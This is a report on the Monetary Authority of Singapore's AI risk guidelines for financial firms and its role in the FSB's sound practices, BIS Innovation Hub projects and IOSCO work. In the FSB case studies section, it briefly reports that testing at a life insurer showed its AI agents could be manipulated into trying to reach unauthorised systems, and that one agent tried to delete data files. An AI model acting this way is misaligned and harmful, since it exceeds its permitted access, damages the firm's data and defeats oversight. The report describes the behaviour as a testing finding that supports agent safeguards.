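# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's international influence on financial AI regulation

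## What does MAS ask of financial firms that use AI, and how can a national regulator influence others?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and its only financial regulator. It runs monetary policy, manages the official foreign reserves and supervises banks, insurers, fund managers, brokers, exchanges and payment firms. Since 2018, MAS has written guidance on how these firms should handle artificial intelligence (AI). Its officials work on the same subject in international bodies, especially the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It is fairly easy to show that MAS took part in that work, but much harder to show that its participation led another regulator to write a different rule.

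### One authority for the whole sector

MAS opened in 1971 under an Act passed the previous year. The government gave it insurance supervision in 1977 and securities regulation in 1984. Many other financial centres split these duties between agencies; Hong Kong, for instance, has separate authorities for banks, securities firms and insurers. MAS can set one definition of AI and one set of expectations for banks, insurers and fund managers without first negotiating with other agencies. But a text that must suit both an international bank and a fund manager with a dozen staff cannot go into much technical detail. It therefore relies heavily on proportionality, the rule that controls should match the size of the firm and the risk of the particular AI use.

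The MAS Act also gives MAS the job of developing Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre, so it promotes the industry that it supervises. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told a Singapore conference on 8 October 2026 that more than 30 financial institutions had set up AI competency centres in the city to build tools for markets at home and abroad, according to *金管局：若使用不谨慎 AI会带来一连串负面影响损害信誉* (2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily. A firm that builds a system in Singapore and runs it in three other countries would prefer all four regulators to make roughly the same demands, and MAS has a commercial reason to want that too.

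### From ethical principles to supervisory expectations

In November 2018 MAS published the FEAT principles, a voluntary set of 14 short statements on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics. They deal mostly with decisions about people. A firm should be able to justify any decision that systematically disadvantages a group. It should hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones, and customers should be able to query a decision and ask for a review.

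A bank could endorse fairness but have no agreed way to tell whether its credit model was fair. MAS therefore convened Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology firms announced in 2019, to turn the FEAT principles into assessment methods. Veritas began with fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing, and by February 2022 it had published methods for all four principles, along with open-source software that firms could run on their own models. Under the fairness method, a firm states what the system is for and whom it might disadvantage, measures that disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes such as age or sex, and keeps checking the system after launch.

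In 2024 MAS carried out a thematic review (an inspection of several firms on one topic) of how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. The review examined whether the banks knew what AI they were running and had it under control, whereas FEAT had concerned the treatment of customers. Mondaq's *Managing artificial intelligence* lists some of the practices MAS regarded as good: forums that bring different departments together to close gaps in oversight, control standards that keep pace with new uses, and clear internal statements on fair and transparent use. MAS addressed these observations to banks, but most would apply equally well to insurers.

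MAS also backed Project MindForge, an industry consortium that started in 2023 with the risks of generative AI. The consortium later issued a handbook for executives, which Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* summarises under 17 "considerations", beginning with a governance model that makes the board and senior management accountable. The full toolkit followed on 20 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority published AI risk management operationalisation handbook supplemented by case studies* counts 24 firms in the consortium, including banks, insurers and capital markets companies. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes the toolkit as covering traditional, generative and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with limited human direction). It contains a detailed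 operating handbook and a supplement of case studies from member firms.

The toolkit came out while MAS was still finalising its own guidelines. MAS consulted on draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Lee's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* describes the change as a move from broad ethical and governance principles to "concrete supervisory expectations". Supervisory expectations are guidance rather than law, but a supervisor uses them to judge how well a firm manages its risks. FEAT remains in place. On its consultation form, MAS described the new Guidelines as a complement to it.

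MAS later reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach, which states the outcomes a firm must reach and leaves the method largely to the firm. This is MAS's own summary of replies to its proposal, and regulated firms naturally prefer rules that give them latitude. In its reply, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities and capital markets firms in Asia, strongly backed the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability.

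### The Guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. The Guidelines set out MAS's expectations roughly in order from the board down to the individual system.

Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that the board and senior management should oversee AI risk by setting the firm's appetite for it, establishing frameworks, policies and procedures to stay within that appetite, and making clear who is accountable for what.

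The firm then has to find where it uses AI, which can be hard because AI arrives inside purchased software and through staff who open a chatbot in a browser. In the consultation paper, MAS proposed that firms keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI uses and rate the materiality of each, meaning how much it would matter if the AI went wrong. The rating had three dimensions: the impact on the firm and its customers, the complexity of the technology, and the degree of reliance on it, including how much autonomy it has. Of the uses Chia mentioned in his October speech, a tool that writes up meetings would normally rate low on impact, since a participant can correct the notes. A tool that analyses portfolios, which he also mentioned, could rate much higher, particularly if nobody rechecks its output before a trade.

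The rating determines how heavy the controls on the system should be, from design or purchase through testing and use to retirement. The consultation paper covered data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and later changes to the system. It included much of the older FEAT material as one group of controls among several.

MAS's expectations are most demanding for AI from outside suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm answers for the AI in the services it delivers, whoever developed or operates it. According to Lianhe Zaobao, firms should also obtain adequate assurance from suppliers and assess whether the product suits its intended purpose. It is unclear how much assurance a mid-sized insurer can get from a large AI developer, but MAS has placed the duty on the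 insurer because it generally supervises insurers and not AI developers. Chia pointed to outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in early September 2026, and warned that if a firm manages its dependence badly, critical services to customers could fail along with the AI platform.

Firms also need capability, meaning skilled people and adequate technology. Chia's speech suggests why MAS treats this as a matter of risk as well as staffing. He argued that if a firm automates blindly and replaces its staff altogether, its monitoring of the AI weakens and the danger of losing control grows.

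All of these expectations are proportionate to how a firm uses AI. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* explains that, under the draft, firms that had built AI into their business processes would need comprehensive measures, while others would need only basic policies suited to their level of use. The final version keeps this principle. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists risk-proportionate application among the key expectations, and MAS lets each firm decide how to meet them based on the nature and scale of its AI use.

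The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. In the final version, Tan reports, firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a tracker entry that cites the MAS document, gives the same dates, with oversight and risk management systems in 2027 and life cycle controls and capability in 2028. The order makes sense, since a firm must list and rate its systems before it can scale its controls to materiality. It also means that the most laborious part of the Guidelines will not apply for almost two years.

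### What force guidelines have

MAS issues several kinds of instrument, and the difference matters when comparing Singapore with other countries. Acts, regulations and MAS notices bind firms, and a breach can bring a penalty. MAS says that contravening its guidelines, which are not binding, is not a criminal offence and attracts no civil penalty, but that how far a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm.

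Firms cannot safely treat this guidance as optional. A bank deals with MAS continually over licences, inspections and new business, and a poor risk assessment affects all of these dealings. MAS can also make guidance legally binding later, as it did in 2019 when it put key elements of its technology risk guidelines into a notice on cyber hygiene. It does not have to do the same for AI, but compliance departments will know the precedent.

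### AI agents

The Guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS evidently thinks general expectations may not be enough for them and will consult the industry again in 2027. Accounts of that plan differ slightly. 观点网's *新加坡金管局发布金融业AI风险管理指引* (2026), a Chinese business news item, describes a consultation on supplementary guidance for agents, whereas Tan reports that MAS will ask what additional guidance would be useful, which leaves more room for the industry to answer that little is needed.

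Industry work has moved faster than the consultation. In July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) places it under BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme that supports responsible AI development in finance. The white paper addresses the problem that agents can act faster than any person could practically supervise. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended action before the agent carries it out, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). For example, if a treasury agent proposed a transfer, the checkpoint would compare the transfer with the agent's mandate and risk limits before any money moved. Firms have tried the framework in payments and treasury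 operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice. It remains an industry proposal, and MAS does not yet expect firms to adopt it.

The subject also has political backing. On 18 November 2026, Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, announced three "National AI Missions" for financial services, including one on safe agentic transactions (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

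### How one regulator can influence another

Four international bodies are relevant here. None can order a national authority to regulate AI in a particular way, and what they publish on AI has legal force only if a national authority writes it into its own rules. The FSB reports to the G20 group of large economies. Its members agree on recommendations, and each decides whether to apply them at home. Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which hosts several standard-setting committees. Its Innovation Hub, whose centres include one in Singapore, builds experimental technology with central banks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the global body of securities regulators. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) is a looser group of regulators that share experience of new financial technology.

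An authority that wants to shape practice abroad therefore has to get others to adopt something voluntarily. One way is to lead a working group, as an MAS deputy managing director did for the FSB's 2026 sound practices on AI. The leader of such a group has a large say in which questions it considers and who drafts the text. Official documents usually name the leader, but the leader's effect is hard to prove because the other members have to agree to the result and may have wanted the same thing anyway. Showing an effect would require successive drafts, minutes, or a participant from another authority willing to describe what the leader changed.

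A regulator can also influence others by supplying material for international reports, which rely on drafts and case studies from members. An authority with a handbook of worked examples from 24 firms has plenty to contribute. The best evidence of this kind of influence is a credit or citation in the published report. An anonymous example that resembles Singaporean practice is much weaker evidence, since large banks do similar things in several countries.

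Joint projects and bilateral agreements are well documented, which makes it easy to read too much into them. A project report that lists two central banks proves that they built something together, but the project influenced regulation only if one of them later cited the work in a rule or used the tool in supervision. Similarly, a memorandum of understanding shows what the parties promised, which is often little more than to exchange information. Only a later change in the partner's guidance, with some sign of where it came from, would show that the promise had an effect.

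Finally, a regulator can copy another without any contact between them. Similar texts are poor evidence of copying, though it is the route people most readily infer from them, because board accountability, inventories and ratings by materiality are common in risk management. In 2011, seven years before FEAT, the US Federal Reserve told banks to keep inventories of their models, so a foreign regulator that asks for an AI inventory in 2026 did not necessarily take the idea from Singapore. Better evidence would be an unusual shared feature, such as the same three rating dimensions in the same words, and the best would be an open acknowledgement in the other regulator's consultation paper. MAS issued its Guidelines eight days before the FSB published the final version of its sound practices. Both texts were in preparation at the same time, so similarity alone cannot show which influenced the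 other. In the statement that Tan quotes, MAS itself pointed to regulators and international bodies that were already "highlighting the need to manage AI risks effectively".

Firms also carry rules across borders without any regulator's help. Digital Policy Alert records that the Guidelines apply on a group basis, which would usually mean they cover the foreign subsidiaries of a bank headquartered in Singapore. Firms can also bring foreign practices into Singapore. Mondaq notes that under the draft, the Singapore branch or subsidiary of a foreign group could rely on its parent's framework for managing AI risk. Evidence of either effect would be in banks' own policy documents, which they seldom publish.

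## What part did MAS play in the FSB's sound practices on AI?

An MAS official led the group that prepared the FSB's sound practices, a set of 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI. When the FSB (2026) announced the draft in June 2026, it named Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, as lead of the AI workstream in its Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chaired that committee. The FSB did not say in the announcement when or how it had chosen Ho. Members may have wanted MAS's experience of writing AI guidance, or the job may have gone to Singapore for reasons that had little to do with AI.

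### From studying risks to advising firms

The FSB had already published three reports on AI, all concerned mainly with the financial system as a whole. In 2017 it assessed AI's implications for financial stability, and in a 2024 update it singled out dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks, and weak models, data and governance. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor firms' adoption of AI. The 2026 project instead addressed the boards and senior managers of individual firms, an audience MAS had been writing for since 2018.

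The FSB worked quickly, publishing its draft on 10 June, taking comments until 22 July and issuing the final report on 15 October. Bowman spoke of "an accelerated timeframe" and wanted the report ready as a deliverable for the US presidency of the G20. Linklaters noted in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* that the draft also appeared amid growing concern about what advanced AI meant for cyber security, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system. The FSB said it had not developed the practices to deal with recent risks from the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help. Ho's statement focused on how fast the technology was changing and did not mention Singapore or the MAS Guidelines, which were then still in draft.

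Many others besides MAS contributed to the sound practices. The FSB says it built on the work of other standard-setting bodies and national and regional authorities, and considered views from financial firms and their technology suppliers.

### The 12 practices

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains four practices on how a firm governs AI as a whole and eight on how it manages each use of AI from conception to retirement.

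Under practice 1, the board and senior management align AI adoption with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite. They might, for example, rule out fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. They also revisit earlier decisions, including decisions not to use AI, because the FSB thinks that not using AI carries risks too. A bank without AI may be worse at catching fraud, for instance. Under practice 2, the firm decides who is responsible for what. Many firms would do this through the "three lines of defence", in which business units assess their own uses of AI, separate risk and compliance staff challenge them, and internal auditors provide independent assurance.

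Under Practice 3, firms bring AI into their existing risk management system and document each use, including its purpose, model, data, accountable people and any dependence on suppliers. For generative AI, they may also keep past versions of their prompts so that they can restore an earlier configuration. Under Practice 4, which covers learning, firms train everyone from junior staff to directors, watch developments outside the firm, and revise their controls after incidents and near misses.

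The rest of the text depends heavily on practice 5, under which firms assess the materiality and risk of each AI use. Materiality is how important the use is to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties. Risk covers features that could cause harm, such as autonomy, complexity or access to sensitive data. The FSB separates the two because a use can rank low on one and high on the other. For example, an AI agent that performs a trivial task may have access to a lot of customer data, and could do serious damage if it acted outside its limits. Firms assess risk both before and after applying controls, and repeat the assessment when something changes, such as when a tool moves from a back-office trial into a core business line.

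Under practice 6, firms weigh cost, skills and business need when they select a model, and the FSB notes that a simpler, cheaper model may be good enough. Practice 7 covers the accuracy, completeness and security of data, including data that suppliers hold. Practice 8 covers explainability, or how well people can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A bank might reasonably accept an opaque model for detecting fraud, where predictive power matters most, but insist on a clearer one for deciding who gets a loan. If a model is hard to explain, the bank can compensate with tighter limits on its use, more testing or closer human review. If the risk still exceeds the bank's appetite, it considers a more explainable system, even one that performs worse.

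Under practice 9, firms test and monitor performance. This is fairly simple when a model predicts a number that the firm can later check. Generative AI often has no single correct output, so more of the testing depends on human judgment. With an agent, the firm must also check whether the agent's steps were appropriate, since it can reach the right result by unacceptable means.

The FSB set out the last three practices in slides for a public event on 7 July. Under practice 10, human oversight should suit the autonomy and risk of each system, and someone should be clearly responsible for it. Under practice 11, on cyber risk, firms include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises, share information, and use AI in their own defence where appropriate. Under practice 12, on outside suppliers, firms adapt the third-party rules they already follow, use available transparency and assurance tools,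 and watch for concentration among suppliers.

### Case studies

The FSB illustrates the practices with examples from real firms, most of them anonymous. One large regional bank used machine learning to look for early signs of trouble among small business borrowers. In 2022 it identified more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying, and over 80% of the borrowers it flagged as at risk avoided default. The FSB does not report how many healthy businesses the models wrongly flagged, or how many of the flagged borrowers would have recovered without the bank's help.

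In another example, some banks review AI agents that they reuse for several tasks, "certify" them for use within set boundaries, and record each agent's permitted scope in the bank's AI inventory. A case in the final report shows why a bank might do this. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

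The clearest Singaporean case in the draft is Project MindForge, which the FSB presents under practice 4 as a way for authorities and firms to learn from one another. But the same case study also covers the AI Consortium that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up in May 2025, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sandbox where firms can pilot generative AI.

### How the practices compare with the MAS Guidelines

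The FSB's practices and the MAS Guidelines cover mostly the same topics. The comparison below uses MAS's consultation draft for the individual controls.

| FSB practice | Nearest MAS expectation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Board and senior management oversee AI risk and set the appetite for it | The FSB also treats AI as a question of business strategy |
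| 2. Governance and accountability | Clear accountability within the firm | Little difference in substance |
| 3. AI in the risk framework; documentation | Risk frameworks and policies; an up-to-date AI inventory | The FSB lets firms build on whatever registers they have |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Skilled people and adequate technology | The FSB adds learning from near misses and from outside the firm |
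| 5. Materiality and risk assessment | A materiality rating based on impact, complexity and reliance | The FSB assesses materiality and risk as separate things |
| 6. Selection | Controls that start at design or purchase | The FSB gives the choice of model a practice of its own |
| 7. Data governance | Data management | Little difference in subject |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Explainability | MAS's older FEAT principles cover much of what customers can ask |
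| 9. Performance management | Testing, monitoring and control of later changes | Little difference in subject |
| 10. Human oversight | Human oversight | Little difference in subject |
| 11. Cyber and ICT risk | AI controls, alongside separate MAS rules on technology risk | MAS has a binding notice on cyber hygiene |
| 12. Third-party risk | Accountability for suppliers' AI; adequate assurance from suppliers | The FSB gives more prominence to concentration among suppliers |
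| No separate practice | Fairness | The FSB deals with bias under other headings |

Fairness comes first in MAS's FEAT principles and remains a distinct control in its draft Guidelines, but none of the FSB's 12 practices is specifically about fairness. The FSB discusses unfair treatment as a risk to consumers and biased data as a data quality problem, and says some bias may be acceptable if it is lawful and fits the firm's risk appetite. The lack of a fairness practice is understandable because the FSB's mandate is financial stability. Still, if MAS had simply transferred its own framework to the FSB, fairness would probably have had its own practice.

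Both texts rely on proportionality. The FSB would let a small firm modify the practices or apply only the relevant ones.

The texts differ far more in force. The FSB calls its practices a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. It "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them, but it does not supervise any bank and cannot penalise one for ignoring them. If a bank in Singapore buys a chatbot and never asks the supplier how it was tested, it has skipped a practice the FSB recommends, but under the Guidelines the lapse can also count against the bank when MAS assesses its risk.

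Optional practices can still gain force if national supervisors start to use some of them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, says the practices are likely to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them.

### What the industry asked for and what the FSB changed

Respondents to the consultation included the American Bankers Association, the German and Spanish banking associations, a South African savings and investment association, and several small AI companies (FSB, 2026).

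The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and capital markets firms, addressed its letter of 21 July to both Bowman and Ho. Its Asian member, ASIFMA, had also replied to MAS's consultation on the Guidelines. The GFMA (2026) broadly supported the work but asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive. The case studies are probably the greater worry, because an inspector who has read about banks that certify their agents might well ask the next bank why it has no certification scheme, even though the FSB offered the example only as an illustration. The wording of the practices adds to this risk. The FSB writes them as statements of what firms do ("Financial institutions define clear roles and responsibilities"), and a supervisor could read these either as descriptions of good firms or as requirements for all firms.

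DIGIT reports that the FSB described the final practices as a flexible framework, not binding international standards. This gave the industry more reassurance than change, because the FSB had said much the same in June. The revisions DIGIT describes mostly added further considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, while the 12 topics stayed the same.

International banks have two other concerns that the report could do little about. One is fragmentation, the cost of meeting different rules on the same subject in each country. The FSB says it wants to foster coordination across jurisdictions, but the practices are voluntary, so each authority can still write its own version. The other is getting information from AI suppliers. In the draft, the FSB recognised that a supplier may change a product's underlying model without adequate notice, and it suggested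 that firms use contracts to secure timely information. The additions on transparency and third-party risk may help firms know what to ask for. But the practices are for financial firms, and a bank with little bargaining power cannot make a large AI developer provide this information.

Not everyone who replied wanted a lighter text. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, broadly agrees with the FSB's list of risks and calls it comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification is pointed because the FSB's job is to protect the stability of the whole system. Twenty banks could each follow all 12 practices and still rely on the same model, which might lead them to sell the same assets at the same time. The FSB described this danger in the draft, but no single firm can do much about it.

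### Did MAS shape the text?

Timing and citations both support the case for MAS's influence. MAS published its draft Guidelines seven months before the FSB's draft, so the official who led the FSB's work came from an authority that had recently thought through most of the same questions. The FSB's citations also show that its drafters used MAS's material. Besides the MindForge case study, the FSB cites page 109 of a 2026 MindForge consortium publication when it says that firms need AI skills at every level from ordinary staff to the board. It cites page 23 of a 2025 MAS publication on how the materiality and risk of an AI use should affect how a firm assesses its performance.

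The FSB's sound practices also draw on a great deal of other material. When the FSB says that authorities stress responsible adoption, it cites MAS alongside the HKMA and the authorities of Japan, Switzerland and Canada. The examples of model-risk guidance for practice 5 come from the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Japan, Canada and the Federal Reserve, although this is where a reader who knows the MAS Guidelines would most expect to find MAS. Model-risk guidance covers how banks test and control their mathematical models, and it called for independent validation and tougher checks on more important models well before MAS or the FSB published their AI texts. Both could have drawn on it.

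The wording of practice 5 suggests the same. All three dimensions of MAS's proposed rating appear in the FSB's draft, but they are arranged differently. The draft places complexity and reliance under risk, in a longer list that includes cyber weaknesses and dependence on suppliers, and defines materiality separately, based on critical operations. A case study on AI inventories does use a phrase close to MAS's own, "risk materiality rating". MAS calls its assessment "risk materiality", whereas the FSB keeps risk and materiality apart elsewhere. An MAS official or a bank that MAS supervises may have supplied the phrase, but it did not change the structure of the practice.

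The overall design also has a plausible source outside Singapore. The FSB says its four governance practices apply across all the others, as in general AI standards, and cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 framework as an example. Skadden says the practices consolidate expectations that were already emerging across major regulators.

In a speech on 7 July, while the consultation was open, Bowman argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and said that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Parts of the FSB's draft fit this agenda well, including its warning about the risks of not adopting AI and its suggestion of streamlined processes for minor uses. Yet MAS also favours lighter controls for low-risk AI, so that suggestion could have come from either the US or Singapore, and most other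 members would have had little reason to object to it.

Ho's position may have given MAS extra say, but it did not give MAS control, because FSB members decide by consensus and the committee above the workstream had an American chair. The published texts support the modest claim that MAS led the work and supplied some of the material, and that the result is compatible with MAS's own Guidelines. They do not show that the FSB would have left out any practice, or written it differently, under another lead.

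The FSB's work may also have influenced MAS, which issued its final Guidelines almost four months after the FSB's draft and 11 weeks after the FSB's consultation closed. By then Ho's workstream had comments from banks, insurers and AI companies in many countries, and MAS could take them into account before finalising its Guidelines.

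## What has MAS done on AI through the BIS, IOSCO, GFIN and bilateral agreements?

MAS's record on AI outside the FSB is uneven. With the BIS, it built a prototype that uses machine learning to help supervisors read data from banks. At IOSCO, an MAS official chaired the task force behind a 2025 paper on AI in capital markets. MAS was a founding member of GFIN, but the British and Dubai regulators led the network's report on AI. In November 2025, MAS and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) agreed a partnership on AI, mainly for testing products and exchanging views.

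### The BIS Innovation Hub in Singapore

MAS and the BIS opened the Innovation Hub's Singapore Centre on 13 November 2019. The centre was one of the Hub's first three, along with those in Hong Kong and Switzerland, and was part of what BIS (2019) called its first global expansion in 17 years.

Each of these centres receives support from its host central bank, as Malay Mail (2019) reported before the launch. In Singapore, that support includes staff. A job advertisement, MAS's *Advisor, Financial Infrastructure & AI, BIS Innovation Hub (2-year Contract)*, describes an MAS employee seconded to the Centre, who reports to its head, leads prototypes and represents the BIS at official meetings. Another advertisement, on the government jobs site Careers@Gov, mentions collaboration with MAS and support from it. MAS presumably pays the people it hires, but neither advertisement explains how it and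 the BIS divide the Centre's other costs.

MAS does not run the Hub. An advisory committee chaired by Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, governs it, according to BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The report lists the post of Singapore Centre head as vacant in April 2026.

AI was not the Centre's original purpose. Its first two projects were a framework for digital identity, consent and data sharing, and a platform where central banks could post regulatory problems for technology firms to solve. Much of its best-known later work concerns payments, including Project Nexus, which links countries' instant payment systems, and Project Dunbar, which tested a shared platform for several central banks' digital currencies. It has also worked on climate risk through Project Viridis, in which the BIS and MAS designed a platform that combines regulatory and climate data (FF News, *BIS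 Innovation Hub and Monetary Authority of Singapore Develop Blueprint*). In the Hub's 2024 programme, the Singapore Centre led an update to a directory of climate data, while an AI project on green finance went to Hong Kong, according to Fintech News Singapore's *CBDCs, Green Finance Among BIS Innovation Hub Projects Announced for 2024* (2024).

The table sets the Singapore work beside two AI projects from other centres.

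| Project | Subject | AI central to it? | MAS's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse (Singapore) | Analysing data about banks | Yes | Partner and co-developer |
| Nexus (Singapore) | Linking instant payment systems | No | Participating central bank |
| Rialto | Instant payments with automated currency exchange | No | Partner, with the central banks of France, Italy and Malaysia |
| Viridis (Singapore) | Climate risk in the financial system | No | Co-developer |
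| Noor (Hong Kong) | Explaining banks' AI models | Yes | Not among the listed partners |
| AISE (Toronto) | AI tools for supervisors | Yes | None recorded; the Bank of Canada is the partner |

### Project Ellipse

Ellipse, which began in January 2021, is MAS's most substantial AI project with the BIS. According to the BIS report *Project Ellipse*, it addressed the difficulty bank supervisors have in judging fast-moving risks from data that arrive infrequently and in outdated formats. The Bank of England, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the consultancy Accenture and the network analysis company FNA supported the work.

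BIS's *Project Ellipse* describes the project's two phases. The first dealt with how banks report. The team built a common data model, a shared set of definitions that would let authorities in different countries read a report the same way. It then used the model to explore machine-executable reporting, in which software carries out reporting instructions without staff having to interpret them. This could give supervisors the more detailed data that the second phase's analytical tools would need.

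In the second phase, the team combined supervisors' existing data on large exposures (a bank's biggest commitments to a single borrower or group) with unstructured material about current events. It then used machine learning to search for correlations between risks, natural language processing to measure sentiment in the text, and network analysis to map the exposures.

Suppose five banks have each lent heavily to the same property developer. Their regular reports show the loans, but the latest figures may be weeks old. If news about the developer turns bad, a system like Ellipse can alert the supervisor and show which banks would take losses. The supervisor still has to check whether the news is true and decide what to do.

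MAS and the BIS finished the prototype in March 2022, and it became the first release on BIS Open Tech, a platform for sharing software as a public good (BIS, 2022). Ho Hern Shin, the MAS deputy managing director who later led the FSB's AI workstream, was MAS's spokesperson for the project. She said that recent technology had opened up possibilities for supervisors to use more granular data (XBRL International, *Project Ellipse completes prototype supervisory analytics platform*, 2022). The prototype showed that the parts could work together, but a demonstration cannot show whether supervisors who use it spot trouble earlier.

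Work on Ellipse continued after the prototype. Ellipse runs on the Data and Knowledge Platform, which MAS is developing, and the BIS invited other authorities to help extend it and build their own applications. After a trial, this collaboration was to run for at least three years, until 30 June 2026, according to the BIS's *Ellipse and the Data and Knowledge Platform*. The Hub also held a hackathon on the platform in November 2025. If a foreign supervisor adopted the software, MAS would directly affect how that supervisor works. The BIS's annual report describes such an outcome for another project, Atlas, a data platform on crypto markets that the Dutch central bank is now implementing. The report's chapter on innovation mentions Ellipse only in connection with the hackathon.

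### Prototypes are not rules

Even wide adoption of Ellipse would not amount to influence over AI regulation in the usual sense. Ellipse is AI that supervisors use to monitor banks, whereas the MAS Guidelines and the FSB sound practices deal with banks' own use of AI. A foreign authority could use Ellipse without having any policy on whether a bank must keep an inventory of its AI.

The Hub does not write such policies. The BIS describes the Hub's projects as experiments that test whether something is technically and practically feasible. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, on which MAS has a seat, sets international standards for banks. A prototype can inform a standard by showing that a requirement is workable, but the committee would still have to negotiate the standard.

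Project Noor comes closer to the questions in the MAS Guidelines. It aims to give supervisors tools to examine the AI models that banks use, for instance to see which factors led a model to refuse a mortgage and whether a small change in the applicant's circumstances would have changed the decision. The Hub's Hong Kong Centre leads Noor, with the HKMA and the FCA as partners, according to BIS's *Project Noor*. MAS has worked on explainability since FEAT but is not among the partners named there. The BIS states that Noor does not aim to prescribe definitive standards, and that banks remain responsible for explaining their own models.

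AI has since become more important to the whole Hub. From 2026 it is one of three priorities, alongside cyber security and tokenisation (recording assets as digital tokens on a shared ledger). The Hub had 31 projects in the financial year to March 2026 and completed 13, partly to concentrate on fewer and larger ones. The new AI work covers financial markets and central banks' own tasks, such as forecasting liquidity. In Toronto, AISE is using synthetic data to test AI for supervisory analysis, starting with the supervision of retail payments (BIS's *Project AISE*). The BIS names AI as a focus of the Toronto, Swiss and Nordic centres. For the Singapore centre, it lists technology for supervision and compliance, central bank digital currencies and market infrastructure. Some of that work may well involve AI, as Ellipse did, but Singapore is not the Hub's main centre for AI.

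### IOSCO

IOSCO's work is closer to regulation, because IOSCO advises the authorities that supervise brokers, exchanges and fund managers. In September 2021, before MAS drafted its current Guidelines, IOSCO set out six measures for firms that use AI and machine learning, covering senior management responsibility, testing, staff skills, outside suppliers, disclosure and data quality. The 2025 MAS draft covers much of the same ground. As a member of IOSCO, MAS may have adopted some of these ideas from the organisation rather than contributed them.

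In March 2025 IOSCO published a consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*. It found that firms were using AI for automated investment advice, trading, research and compliance, including checks for money laundering. The main risks it identified were malicious use, flaws in models and data, dependence on a few outside suppliers, and poor interaction between people and AI, such as staff trusting a system too much. The paper was meant to give supervisors a shared understanding of the technology before IOSCO decided whether to develop tools or recommendations.

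Lim Tuang Lee, an assistant managing director of MAS, chaired IOSCO's Fintech Task Force, which was responsible for the AI paper. This is a documented leadership role like Ho's at the FSB, though probably a less direct one, because the task force also handled crypto-assets and tokenisation, and a separate working group within it prepared the paper.

IOSCO published the next stage, the *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, on 25 May 2026, about two weeks before the FSB's draft sound practices. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) places it in a phased programme to help securities regulators decide how to respond to AI. There is no record of MAS helping to draft the toolkit, and its 2025 chairmanship is not evidence that it led this work too.

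The toolkit is for supervisors, while the FSB's practices are for firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report* (2026), the toolkit covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents, and regulators can use it under any legal model. It sets out areas that supervisors should consider and practical tools for examining them. In the IA talks AI podcast episode *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), IOSCO's director for standards development, Kris Nathanail, discussed questions that regulators can ask firms about adopting AI safely.

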